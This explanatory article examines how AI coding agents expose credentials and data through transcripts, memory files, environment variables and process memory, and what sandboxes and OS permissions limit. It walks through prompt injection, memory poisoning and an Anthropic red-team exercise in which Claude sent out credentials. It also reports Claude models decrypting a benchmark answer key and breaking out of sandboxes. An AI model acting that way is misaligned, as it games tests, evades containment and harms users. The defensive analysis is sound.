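# How AI agents expose data through memory, files and running processes, and what sandboxing limits

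## What a running agent consists of and what other programs can see

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that lets it run commands, edit files and call outside services. Programmers use agents to write and test software, and other people use them to handle email, calendars and spreadsheets. This work requires real data, and as the agent runs, copies of that data accumulate in files on the disk, in the memory of running programs and on the servers it connects to. Other programs on the same computer can read much of this data. The agent can also read most of what those programs keep, so someone who turns it against its user could use it to reach their data too. A sandbox, meaning an environment that restricts which files, processes and connections a program can reach, reduces the exposure. How much it does so depends on how the agent's parts fit together and on the operating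 system's rules for access to data.

### One tool call, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an engineering post from OpenAI, explains that a model can propose a command but cannot execute it. The agent program is ordinary software that sends text to the model, receives its requests and carries them out. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agent programs for software development. They often run on the user's computer, while the model runs on a company's server.

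*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a developer's request, such as fixing a failing test. The agent program assembles a long text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the current folder and the developer's message, and sends it to the model server. The server returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to run the project's tests. For a tool call, the agent program starts a new process to run the command, appends whatever the command prints to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the server. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of calls.

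So anything a command prints leaves the laptop. If the test run prints a database password in an error message, the agent program sends the password to the model server, and sends it again with every later request until it replaces the conversation with a shorter version. OpenAI's server offers an option that avoids resending everything, but Bolin writes that Codex does not use it, partly to support customers who have chosen to have OpenAI retain none of their data.

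The agent program also keeps its own record. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the user's home directory, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, so that the user can later resume the session or go back to an earlier point in it. After even one tool call, then, data may lie in all of these places:

- The workspace is the folder the developer has given the agent to work in. It holds the project's files, including those the agent has changed.
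- The transcript is the saved record of the session, with the file contents and command output that the agent saw.
- Memory files are notes that an agent keeps on disk and reloads in later sessions.
- Process memory is the working memory (RAM) of a running program. The agent program's process memory holds the current conversation, among other things.
- Environment variables are named values that a program receives from whatever program started it. Developers often use them to pass along passwords and tokens.
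- Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to services. They may sit in files, in environment variables or in the operating system's own password store.
- The model server has received the conversation, and the laptop's operating system has no say over that copy.

### How the operating system decides who can read what

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls files, memory, devices and processes. A process is a running program with its own memory. When a process needs something outside that memory, such as the contents of a file, it makes a system call, a request that the kernel can grant or reject with an error. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that almost every attempt to read stored data has to pass through this narrow interface. That makes the kernel a good place to enforce a limit,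 because a program cannot get past it with persuasive wording.

Permissions are the ordinary limit on access to files. Linux gives each file nine permission bits, according to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*. Three control whether the file's owner can read, write or execute it, three do the same for members of a named group of users, and three for everybody else. When a process tries to access a file, the kernel uses the owner's bits if the process has the owner's user ID. If it doesn't, the kernel uses the group's bits if the process belongs to the file's group, and the bits for everybody else if not. Processes run by the superuser, root, bypass these checks. macOS has the same scheme, and Windows also ties file access to accounts, though it records the permissions differently.

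When the kernel applies the nine bits, it checks which account a process belongs to, not which program it is running. A new process ordinarily gets its account from its parent. On Linux, it inherits copies of the parent's user and group IDs (*credentials(7)*). When the developer starts an agent, the agent program therefore runs under the developer's user ID, as do the commands it starts and the scripts those commands start.

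For example, Claude Code on Linux stores its login token in a file that only the file's owner can read and write. A colleague with a separate account on the same machine gets an error when they try to open it, but a text editor, a game or a second agent running under the owner's account can open it.

Google's Chromium project, which develops the code underlying Chrome, considers attacks by software running under the user's account to be outside the browser's threat model. Its *Chrome Security FAQ* says that no application can defend against these attacks, since such software can "read any data your user account owns".

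Android gives every app its own user ID, so the rule originally meant to separate users separates apps instead. An app that tries to read another app's private files fails the same check as the colleague does on the laptop. Android's *Application Sandbox* documentation notes that getting past this check on a properly configured device generally requires compromising the kernel. Command-line programs on a laptop are not separated this way by default.

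### A laptop without a sandbox

For example, a developer's laptop might have a single user account. The project folder contains the code that an agent will work on. The home directory contains a file, readable only by its owner, with a credential for the company's cloud account. The terminal where the developer starts the agent has an environment variable containing a token for the company's code-hosting service. A browser is open and logged in to the developer's email. A second agent, from a different vendor, is working on another project.

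| What is on the laptop | What the unsandboxed agent can read |
|---|---|
| Project folder | All of it, including any configuration files with passwords in them |
| Cloud credential in the home directory | The whole credential, because the agent runs under the owner's user ID |
| Token in an environment variable | The token, because the agent program inherits the terminal's variables |
| Browser | The files in which it keeps history, cookies and saved passwords, some of them encrypted |
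| Second agent | Its workspace, transcripts and memory files, and its login token if that lies in an ordinary file |

The agent can open files that belong to root or another account only if the files' permissions allow it. Kernels have separate rules for reading the process memory of the browser or the second agent.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) notes that a coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access as its user. Claude Code has a sandbox for the commands it runs, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default and does not work on native Windows. Without it, Claude Code relies on checks before an action goes ahead. In manual mode, for instance, it asks before its file tools access anything outside the project folder. Anthropic acknowledges that this boundary is only a prompt, and that a command the user approves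 can still write anywhere the user's account can.

Encryption does not always protect browser data from other programs that can access the user's files. *User Profiles* (Somé and Durumeric, 2025) examined the folders in which browsers keep their users' data. Firefox stored cookies unencrypted. Chromium-based browsers encrypted them, and both families encrypted saved passwords, but the researchers got past the encryption in each case using only access to the user's files. Many cookies prove to a website that the user has already logged in, so a stolen copy can work as well as a password. Tor Browser, which stores almost nothing, was an exception, and Safari withstood most of the attacks.

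Browser makers disagreed about who was responsible for fixing this. Some told the researchers that protecting files is the operating system's job, which is also Chromium's general position. Somé and Durumeric argue that browsers should encrypt the entire profile and tie it to the machine. By 2025, makers had begun work on related defences, including cookies that work on only one device, but few had adopted them. Until such measures are common, it seems safest to assume that an agent with full access to the home directory also has the browser's logins.

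Pirch and colleagues tested whether an outsider could exploit this kind of access. They installed four general-purpose agents, each in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and posed as an outsider writing to the agent through a chat service. Two of their attacks tried to obtain the environment variables and stored credentials, with up to three attempts each. Both succeeded against OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that has no sandbox by default. Both failed against IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, which ran with some form of sandboxing. The four agents differ in more than their sandboxes, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of sandboxing. It also makes Nanobot look somewhat safer than it is by default, because the researchers switched on its sandbox, which is normally off. Still, the results are what one would expect from the account rule.

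### Two directions of exposure

Every program on the laptop runs under one account, so other programs can read the agent's data and a compromised agent can read theirs. A compromised agent here means one that acts against its user's interests, whether because of an attacker's instructions, malicious code or its own misbehaviour.

Another program could steal an agent's data in much the same way that programs already steal data from browsers. Somé and Durumeric list reports of malicious open-source packages that took saved passwords, cookies and even whole browser profiles from the machines they were installed on. An agent's transcripts are stored in the same home directory with the same permissions, and they may contain passwords that were never saved in a browser.

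A sandbox around the agent restricts what the agent can open, but a malicious package running outside the sandbox can still read any transcript stored in the home directory. To prevent this from exposing secrets, the developer would have to confine the package as well or keep secrets out of the transcript. However, when the agent itself installs a package or runs a test suite, that code starts with the same access as the agent, so the sandbox confines it too.

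When the agent itself reads sensitive data, the harm usually comes later, when the data leaves the machine or someone uses it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) proposes a way to police agents' system calls. Its threat model allows the agent to read the passwords and keys around it and requires only that they never reach an untrusted server. This is reasonable because many tasks need a credential, but it leaves little room for error, since one shell command can both read a secret and send it out. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) identifies running commands as the broadest power a coding agent has, because an unrestricted command can read secrets and reach the network with all of the user's privileges.

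### Three sources of risk, and one kind of limit

In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic gives three reasons an agent may read or send the wrong data: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse ranges from deliberate harm to running a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehaviour means the model takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and one recognised the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. In the company's experience, more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid.

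External attackers can attack the agent program with conventional hacking or manipulate the model through prompt injection. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. In a coding project, the instructions might be in the documentation, a file of guidance for agents or the output of a test. The weakness is hard to remove because a model receives its user's instructions and everything else it reads as one stream of text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes agents as unable to reliably tell the user's instructions from the other text.

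Some incidents fit more than one of these categories. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A legitimate user had entered an attacker's instruction. Anthropic calls this a direct prompt injection, and notes that its model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect because they rely on what the user asks for.

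Limiting what an agent can access does not depend on knowing who caused a request. If the kernel blocks access to a credential file, it does so whether the request came from the user, the model or an attacker, because it checks only the process and the file. Anthropic similarly notes that if credentials never enter a sandbox, nothing inside can send them anywhere, whatever the reason.

Other defences make harm less likely but don't rule it out. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. Human approval is even less reliable. Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as they saw more prompts. Permission prompts therefore seem to stop few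 commands, though users may not have approved anything harmful, since most commands an agent proposes are presumably fine.

An agent cannot use what it cannot open, so the developer has to leave some things within its reach, and those stay exposed to misuse, misbehaviour and attack. On the laptop, an agent confined to the project folder can still damage or leak the project. The limit can also fail through an escape, in which code inside a sandbox gains access it should have been denied to the host, the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs. Attackers can cause escapes, but Anthropic has also seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task. Data can also leak through a side channel, in which one program infers another's data from timing or shared hardware without making any forbidden read.

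## Files an agent leaves on disk

When a developer closes the terminal, the agent's processes end, but many of the files those processes wrote remain on disk. On the example laptop, these files are in the home directory and the project folder and belong to the developer's account, so the second agent or any package the developer installs can open them. What a thief could learn from the files depends mostly on what the agent program saves and when it deletes it.

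### Transcripts and the files around them

Claude Code keeps its transcripts as plain text. According to Anthropic's documentation, they include anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and text the user pasted. If the agent opens a configuration file to debug a failed database connection, the password in that file ends up in the transcript, even if the agent never mentions it. The developer may not know this second copy exists. File permissions are the transcripts' only protection, according to Anthropic, and they don't stop other programs running under the same account from reading them.

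Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. Users can shorten this to as little as one day. They can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts at all, but then they can't resume sessions later. Since version 2.1.248, Claude Code has kept transcripts of sessions that the user started or last continued in the Claude desktop app or in Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, indefinitely unless the user sets a separate limit. An employer's central settings can override this. Claude Code also pauses the clean-up when it can't safely determine the retention period, such as when a settings file is unreadable. Because Claude Code does the deleting itself, old transcripts presumably stay on the disk of a developer who has stopped using it.

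Files other than the transcript can also hold session data. The table lists the main files that do, with the default rules from Anthropic's documentation.

| File | What it holds | When Claude Code deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Every message, tool call and result | After 30 days, with the exceptions above |
| Large tool results | Output too long for the transcript itself | After 30 days |
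| Copies of edited files | Each file as it was before Claude changed it | After 30 days, or sooner if there are many newer copies |
| Pasted text | Long passages the user pasted | After 30 days |
| Scratchpad | Drafts, helper scripts and intermediate results | Together with the transcript |
| Prompt history | Every prompt the user typed, with the time and project | Not automatically, for most users |
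| Memory files | Claude's notes to itself about a project | Not automatically |
| Heap snapshot | A copy of the agent program's process memory | Not automatically |

Copies of edited files let a user undo changes, but they can also preserve what the user wanted to remove. If the user asks Claude to take a password out of a source file, the copy from before the edit still contains it.

A heap snapshot exists only if someone has run a diagnostic command, usually to find out why Claude Code is using too much memory. It contains the whole conversation and any credentials the program held when the command ran. Anthropic's command for deleting what Claude Code has stored about a project does not remove heap snapshots, so users have to find and delete them by hand.

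Codex also saves transcripts by default, in its own folder in the home directory. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says users can turn them off or cap the size of the history file, in which case Codex drops the oldest entries first. It describes no equivalent of Claude Code's 30-day deletion. Unlike an age limit, a size cap may leave old transcripts on disk for years if someone uses Codex only occasionally. OpenAI's example cap is 100 MiB, enough for roughly 100 million characters of plain English text.

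### Saved command approvals

When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, the user can allow it once or always. The security company Lakera explains that if the user chooses "always", Claude Code writes the exact command to a settings file in the project folder and does not ask about it again. This also saves any credential in the command, such as an access token that a developer included to test a web service.

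The approval stays in this file until someone removes it, because the 30-day clean-up covers only Claude Code's folder in the home directory. The file is also in the project folder, which is the folder developers are most likely to share. Anthropic says Claude Code sets git, the version-control program, to ignore the file when it saves settings there, but the file can still end up in a published package. Packages for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code, include everything in the project folder, including the settings file, unless the developer has specified what to include or leave out. npm gives no warning about the file.

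In 2026, Lakera measured how often this happens. Its researchers wrote a program that followed npm's public feed of changes, downloaded each new or updated package and looked for the settings file. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 (just under 1%) contained one. Thirty-three of those files, from 30 packages, held credentials. These included npm publishing tokens, GitHub access tokens, tokens that give full control of a Telegram bot, and one npm username, password and email address in plain text.

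About one in 1,550 of the packages leaked a credential in this way. Even one npm publishing token could let a stranger release an altered version of a package to everyone who installs it. The leaks happened because developers approved a command and later published their work, both routine steps that require no attacker.

The figures are weaker evidence about Claude Code users in general. Lakera examined only packages published or updated on the public registry during its scan, so it missed settings files that stayed on laptops or went into private projects. Its finding that one in thirteen files contained credentials applies only to files published by mistake, and developers who make that mistake may also be less careful about what they approve. Some of the passwords were for test accounts on developers' own machines, and Lakera does not report how many of the other credentials still worked.

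A developer can prevent the leak by excluding Claude Code's folder from the package before publishing it. If the package has already been published, Lakera advises replacing every credential the file contained, because marking a version as deprecated does not delete it from npm and other people may already have copies.

### Credentials and service settings

An agent program needs a login for its own model server and often for other services too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code on macOS stores its credentials in the Keychain, the system's encrypted password store. If the Keychain is unavailable, it uses a plain text file, as it does on Linux. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* describes a check of version 2.1.257 on Linux, after the user had connected Claude Code to several outside services. The file held the Claude login and access tokens for the connected services,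 including one for monitoring data at the internet company Cloudflare. A program that copies this file may gain access to several companies' services.

According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, Codex can keep its login either in a plain text file or in the operating system's password store. OpenAI's sample configuration lists the file as the default. The file stays on disk until the user logs out, and for users who sign in with ChatGPT, Codex renews the tokens as it runs. OpenAI tells users to treat the file like a password. For a machine without a browser, OpenAI prefers that users sign in with a one-time code, but it lists copying the file from another machine as a fallback. This works because the file alone is usually enough to log in, so a thief who copied it could usually log in too.

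An agent's service settings record which outside services it connects to and how. Claude Code keeps the user's personal list in a file in the home directory. Each time it rewrites the file, it saves a copy of the previous version, and it keeps the five latest copies. If the user removes a token from these settings, an older copy may still contain it.

Developers also keep credentials in their project folders. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, every tool call the user permits can reach a plain text secret in the workspace, and so can any malicious instructions that steer one of those calls. Anthropic suggests rules that stop Claude Code from reading such files. If a rule works, it also keeps the secret out of the transcript.

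### Copies of the shell environment

Developers customise the shell, the program that interprets the commands they type, and expect an agent's commands to behave like their own. Claude Code and Codex therefore save a copy of the shell's set-up when they start and apply it to the commands they run. Anthropic says Claude Code's copy contains shortcuts, functions and options. Claude Code deletes the copy on a normal exit, and the 30-day clean-up removes any left by a crash.

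Codex's copy also included environment variables, which often contain tokens. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, a post by Vaughan on a personal blog about Codex, describes this flaw based on two reports that users filed in the project's public issue tracker in July 2026. Codex saved all the variables to a plain text file except the two that record the current and previous folders. On the example laptop, the file would include the token for the code-hosting service, which the developer may never have saved to a file.

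Codex could remove variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names before passing the others to a command. But it did not apply this filter to the saved copy, which Vaughan attributes to OpenAI having designed the two features separately. Developers who used a password manager were also at risk if their shell fetched a token from the manager each time it started. Codex ran the same start-up instructions to make its copy, which some users noticed because their Macs unexpectedly asked for a fingerprint. It could then save the fetched token without encryption.

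One of the July reports proposed a fix that would leave out variables with well-known secret names or typical endings such as "_PASSWORD". In October 2026, OpenAI changed how Codex handles commands it runs on remote machines, according to descriptions of code changes collected in Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026). Where the change works, Codex replaces credentials with placeholders before it applies the saved shell set-up. The descriptions concern remote commands, so they don't establish that OpenAI has fixed the copies Codex makes for local ones. Anyone who used Codex locally in mid-2026 has reason to look for old copies and replace the credentials in them.

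### Memory files

Agents keep memory files so that users don't have to repeat themselves in every session. Claude Code's memory files are exempt from the 30-day clean-up, so a note can stay on disk long after the transcript of the session that produced it is deleted.

Codex's memory is off by default. Once a user turns it on, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for some time and then summarises the useful parts in local files, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. The files can include the user's preferences, recurring tasks and known problems, along with supporting evidence from the conversation. Codex removes secrets from the text it generates, but OpenAI advises users to check the files before sharing them.

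Some memory features collect information from outside the agent's own sessions. Chronicle, an optional preview feature for Codex on macOS, regularly captures the screen. OpenAI's servers process the captures, and Codex saves the resulting summaries on the user's computer as unencrypted memory files, according to OpenAI's *Chronicle*. While Chronicle is running, it deletes captures older than six hours. OpenAI warns that captures and memories may contain sensitive information and that other programs on the computer can access them. Vaughan (2026) describes another Codex feature, Computer History, which also stores its memory files unencrypted. It records activity in the browser, the code editor and the terminal, even where Codex was not involved.

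Such features can leave information in the agent's folder that the agent never needed for a task. For example, an email open on the screen may end up in a summary. The mail program may encrypt its own files or keep messages on a server, but neither protects the summary.

### A theft of an agent's files

In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported that malware had taken the files of someone who used OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Pirch and colleagues attacked in their tests. The malware was an infostealer, a type of program that searches a computer for passwords and other valuable files and sends them to an attacker. It took three kinds of material:

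- The main settings file contained the user's email address, the location of the workspace and a token for connecting to the agent. If the agent accepted connections from outside, an attacker could use the token to control it remotely.
- A second file contained the private key that identifies the user's device to OpenClaw. With it, an attacker could sign messages as that device and perhaps reach other services paired with it.
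- The memory files and a file describing the agent's personality came too. Hudson Rock expected the memory files to contain daily logs, private messages and calendar entries. It inferred this partly from the personality file, which told the agent to be bold about reading and organising things.

The user can replace a stolen token or key, but can do little about private messages that someone else has already read.

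The infostealer collected OpenClaw's folder through a general routine that searched for certain file extensions and folder names. It had no component made for OpenClaw. The case shows that malware already in circulation can take an agent's files, whether or not its makers had agents in mind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* took it as a sign that attackers were now actively hunting for agents' secrets, but one infection by a general-purpose program is weak evidence for that. Hudson Rock expects malware makers to add dedicated components for agents, as they did earlier for Chrome and Telegram.

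### Text planted in memory

An attacker can also exploit memory files by getting text into them. Suppose the developer asks an agent to compare several software libraries, and one of the web pages it reads contains a hidden instruction always to recommend a certain package. This is an ordinary prompt injection, and without memory its effect would normally end with the session. With memory, it can continue:

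1. The agent reads the page, and the instruction enters the conversation.
2. The agent program or the model summarises the conversation and saves the instruction as if it were one of the developer's preferences.
3. In the next session, the agent program loads the memory file and sends its contents to the model along with the developer's request.
4. The model reads the planted text as part of its own notes, perhaps with nothing to indicate that it came from a web page.

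The instruction can take effect in later sessions even if the developer never visits the page again. By then, Claude Code may have deleted the transcript, which would have been the easiest way to find out where the instruction came from. Persistence also helps an attacker whose injections rarely work, since one success can affect many sessions.

An attacker can also tamper with the memory files without using a web page, because any program running under the developer's account can ordinarily write to them as well as read them. Instruction files that a team keeps in a project pose a similar problem, because the agent loads them in every session and colleagues receive them through git. But a colleague who reviews changes to the project may notice a strange new instruction, whereas nobody routinely reviews the memory files in a developer's home directory.

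OpenAI acknowledges that Chronicle increases the risk of prompt injection, because Codex may follow malicious instructions that appear on a website the user has open. The agent doesn't have to visit the site itself. OpenAI gives no estimate of how often such an attack would succeed.

According to OpenAI, Codex has a setting that keeps conversations out of memory if they used web search or connected services. This closes the route in the example above, but it also excludes the many useful conversations that involve a web search. The setting would presumably not exclude an instruction in the documentation of a project that the developer had downloaded, because the agent reads that as a local file. Users can also turn memory off for individual conversations, which helps if they know beforehand that the material is untrustworthy.

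After a suspected injection, the developer has to check the memory and instruction files that a new session will load, because starting a new session is not enough on its own. These files are plain text, so people can read and correct them without special software.

### Deleting and redacting

A shorter retention period reduces what malware can find. With a one-day limit, an infostealer that runs once gets a day of Claude Code transcripts instead of a month. The limit is less useful against malware that stays on the machine, which can copy each transcript as it appears. It also doesn't affect copies elsewhere, and Vaughan mentions that saved credentials can end up in backup systems and cloud synchronisation. If someone has already copied a token, deleting the original doesn't disable the copy, and only the service that issued the token can do that.

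When a user agrees to share a transcript with Anthropic, Claude Code removes known patterns of keys and tokens before the upload but sends source code, file contents and the rest of the conversation unchanged, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. The transcript on the user's disk still contains any credential that a tool read or a command printed. One possible reason for not redacting this copy is that a resumed session has to continue from what the model saw.

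Redaction by pattern matching works best for tokens with a fixed format, such as a standard prefix followed by a set number of characters. Ordinary passwords, customer addresses and confidential business plans have no such format. Redaction also doesn't remove planted instructions, which look like any other sentence.

Keeping the secret from reaching the agent is more reliable. OpenAI's placeholders for remote Codex commands do this for some credentials. The command receives a meaningless value, and a separate program swaps in the real credential when the command contacts the right service. If the command prints its credential in an error message, only the placeholder enters the transcript. But this works only for credentials that the agent program recognises, and only for data that the agent can do without. An agent has to see source code to edit it, so the code will be in the transcript.

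### Keychains and encryption

A keychain is an encrypted store that the operating system provides for passwords and keys, so that a program can leave them out of its own files. For example, the command-line tool from the software company Grafana can keep a credential in the keychain and only a reference to it in the settings file. Someone who copies the settings file gets the reference, which is useless without access to the keychain. This would help against an infostealer that only collects files, like the one that took the OpenClaw user's token and private key. Claude Code and Codex can both use a keychain for their logins, though Codex users have to choose it, and neither tool stores its transcripts there.

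Full-disk encryption protects transcripts and other files against threats such as the theft of a laptop that is switched off. But once the developer has logged in, the operating system decrypts files for every process that has permission to read them, so malware running under the developer's account can read the same text as the agent program.

An agent program could instead encrypt its transcripts with its own key, but it would need that key whenever the developer resumed a session. If the key were stored in a file in the home directory, or in a keychain that serves any program in the developer's session, malware could get it too and decrypt the transcripts. Somé and Durumeric found much the same weakness when they tested browsers' encryption.

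This kind of encryption would still stop a program that copies files without looking for the key. To get past it, the program's makers would have to learn how each agent stores its key and write code to fetch it. Infostealers already do this for Chrome, so the protection might not last long once agents become a common target.

Encryption is more useful when access to the user's account is not enough to get the key. The operating system can check which program is asking for it, as macOS can do for Keychain entries, or the user can type a password each time. Password prompts would become tiresome with an agent that works all day, and people who approve most requests might type the password without thinking. Checking the program is less trouble for the user, but it fails if malware can take control of the approved program or read the key from its memory. While the agent is running, its memory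 also holds the current conversation in readable form, even if the files on disk are well encrypted.

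## Process memory, environment variables and local connections

A running agent's process memory contains the conversation and usually at least one credential, and the commands the agent starts may hold more credentials. How exposed this data is depends on which secrets each process receives, which other processes the kernel allows to inspect it, and what it reveals through its own connections.

### How a secret spreads from process to process

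A new process ordinarily receives a copy of its parent's environment variables. On the example laptop, the terminal has a token for the company's code-hosting service. Suppose the developer starts an agent there and asks it to add a library to the project:

1. The shell starts the agent program, which receives a copy of the token.
2. The agent program starts a package manager to install the library, and the package manager receives a copy.
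3. The package manager runs the library's installation script, which a stranger wrote, and the script receives a copy too.

Even if the installation doesn't need the token, the script can read it without the kernel's permission because a copy is in the script's own memory.

Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026) points out that every command Codex runs, from a test suite to a git push, inherits variables from the user's shell. These often include cloud credentials, session tokens and database addresses that contain passwords. Claude Code users can also list variables in its settings file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code writes these into its own environment, replacing any shell values with the same names. A token in that file can therefore reach the agent's commands even if the shell never had it.

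Each process has its own copy of its environment variables, so removing a variable from the terminal does not affect programs that are already running. Linux also makes the environment each program started with available as a readable file. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), this file does not reflect changes the program later makes to its variables. A program that reads a token and then deletes the variable can therefore leave the token readable in that file.

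### Who can look inside a process on Linux

Debuggers need to examine other programs, so operating systems provide ways to do it. Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* describes two levels of access. "Read" access covers less dangerous operations, including reading the variables a program started with. "Attach" access covers more dangerous ones, such as taking control of a process with a debugger, which makes its whole memory available. A process can always inspect itself. To inspect another, it has to pass these checks at either level:

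- It must have the same user and group IDs as the target, or a special privilege that root normally has.
- The target must not be marked as protected, unless the process asking has that privilege.
- Any additional security module on the system must allow the access.

On a laptop with one user account, nearly every program passes the check on IDs. Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* calls this a "particularly troubling weakness", since an attacker who took over a chat program could go on to extract credentials from the browser. Yama is a security module that restricts attaching. It has four levels:

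| Yama level | Who can attach to a running process |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any process under the same account, if the target is not protected |
| 1 (default) | A process that started the target, directly or through other processes, or one that the target has named |
| 2 | Only a process with the special privilege |
| 3 | No process, and nobody can lower the level until the machine restarts |

Privileged processes can also attach at level 1. At that level, the second agent on the laptop can't attach to the first, because neither started the other. A malicious installation script can't attach to the agent program that started it either, although the program can attach to the script.

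However, Yama restricts only attaching. Reading a program's starting environment needs only "read" access, so Yama does not prevent it, even at level 3. On Linux, the second agent can ordinarily read every variable the first one started with, including the token.

A program can prevent this by marking itself as protected, which blocks both levels of access for unprivileged processes. The program that holds a user's SSH keys for remote logins does this, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, many others do not. Programs started by a protected program don't inherit the mark, so if a protected agent program passes a token to a command, other processes may be able to read it from the command.

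Some sandboxes weaken Yama by running the agent in a user namespace, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own set of user IDs and privileges. According to the Linux man-pages, a process outside the namespace has every privilege over the processes inside if it runs under the account that created the namespace. It can therefore attach to them even at Yama levels 1 and 2. The sandbox still restricts the agent, but it may make the agent's memory easier for a malicious program elsewhere in the developer's account to read.

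On a shared machine, Linux by default lets every user see the command lines of everyone's processes, so a colleague with a separate account can read a password that an agent includes in a command. The colleague can't read the agent's environment variables, because the user IDs don't match. Linux man-pages' *proc(5)* describes a setting that blocks access to the details of other users' processes and, at a stricter level, hides those processes from listings. The setting doesn't hide a user's processes from other programs run by the same user, so it wouldn't help on the laptop with one account.

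### Protected processes on macOS

macOS is stricter about programs that share an account. Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, explained on a mailing list that traditional Unix treats all of a user's processes as essentially equal, whereas Apple has to protect one app from another even when the same user runs both.

A comment in Apple's kernel source, in Apple's *bsd/kern/kern_sysctl.c*, lists the conditions for reading another process's environment variables. Besides running as the same user or as root, on an ordinary Mac the reader needs one of these to be true:

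- The target's code signature does not mark it as restricted.
- The user has turned off System Integrity Protection, which guards parts of macOS even against root.
- The reader has a particular entitlement, a permission that forms part of a program's signature.

r-lib, which maintains a process-inspection tool for the programming language R, says that its function for reading another process's variables usually doesn't work on macOS nowadays. Unsigned programs are an exception.

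Access to memory also depends on signatures. A debugger can attach to a signed process only if the process has an entitlement that allows it, according to *Debugging on macOS*, part of the Godot game engine's documentation. Apps with this entitlement can't pass notarization, Apple's malware check for software distributed outside its store. Apple also blocks debuggers from attaching to its own system processes, even when they run as root, according to its *Runtime Protections* (2015).

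Notarized apps must also use the hardened runtime, a set of restrictions on what can happen inside a running program. According to Apple's *Hardened Runtime*, the runtime prevents other software from injecting code into the program, substituting its libraries or tampering with its memory. Without this protection, if an agent keeps its login in the Keychain, code injected into the agent program could request that login under the program's name. Developers can switch off individual protections with entitlements, so a notarized app may not have all of them.

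A developer's Mac may therefore have well-protected apps alongside small tools, compiled locally or downloaded unsigned, that have much less protection. None of these rules affects inheritance, so on macOS, as on Linux, the installation script in the example has its own copy of the token and doesn't need to inspect another process.

### Crash dumps and swap space

Process memory can also end up on disk. When a program crashes, the operating system may save a crash dump, a copy of some or all of the program's memory, so that programmers can find the cause. A full dump of an agent program can contain the same things as the heap snapshots described earlier. Unlike those snapshots, a crash dump doesn't require anyone to run a command, so the user may not know it exists. On Linux, a process marked as protected ordinarily leaves no crash dump.

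When RAM runs short, the kernel moves parts of process memory to an area of the disk called swap space. Ordinary programs can't read swap directly, so the main danger is someone with root access or physical possession of the disk. macOS encrypts swap, but Linux does so only if the person who set up the machine included it in the disk encryption. A program can ask the kernel to keep certain memory out of swap, and programs that handle encryption keys often do. This is less practical for an agent's conversation, because it is long and the agent program copies it many times while building each request.

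Tools that create memory dumps on request need unusual privileges. In macOS 15.0, one such tool had an overly broad entitlement that let it read the memory of any process, even with System Integrity Protection on. According to Help Net Security's *macOS vulnerability allowed Keychain and iOS app decryption without a password* (2025), the researcher Koh M. Nakagawa showed that an attacker could use the tool to recover the key to a user's login keychain and decrypt the keychain without the password. Apple removed the entitlement in macOS 15.3. On an affected Mac, an attacker could have obtained an agent's login even if the agent program had stored it in the Keychain as Anthropic intends, because the system process that manages the keychain must keep the key in memory.

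### Secrets taken from running builds

In March 2025, an attacker took secrets from running processes in many software projects by altering tj-actions/changed-files, a component that identifies which files a proposed change affects. Projects add such components, known as actions, to the automated builds that GitHub runs for them. A build may need credentials, for example to publish a finished package, and a process on the build machine holds them while the build runs.

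More than 23,000 code repositories used the action, according to a warning from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre. The altered version extracted secrets from the process that ran each build and wrote them to the build's log. Anyone who can read a repository can read its logs, according to SC Media, so secrets in a public project's logs were visible to everyone. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* reported no evidence that the altered action had sent the secrets to a remote server, but an attacker could have read them in the public logs.

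The secrets included access keys, GitHub and npm tokens and private encryption keys, according to *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA told affected projects to check builds from 12 to 15 March and replace every exposed secret immediately. Version 46.0.1 of the action fixed the problem. The figure of 23,000 includes all users of the action. Fewer must have leaked secrets, because some projects ran no builds on those days and others had no secrets to expose.

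ADGM says the attacker got in using a compromised GitHub token belonging to the project's automated account. The leaked logs contained more GitHub tokens, any of which might have allowed a similar attack on another project.

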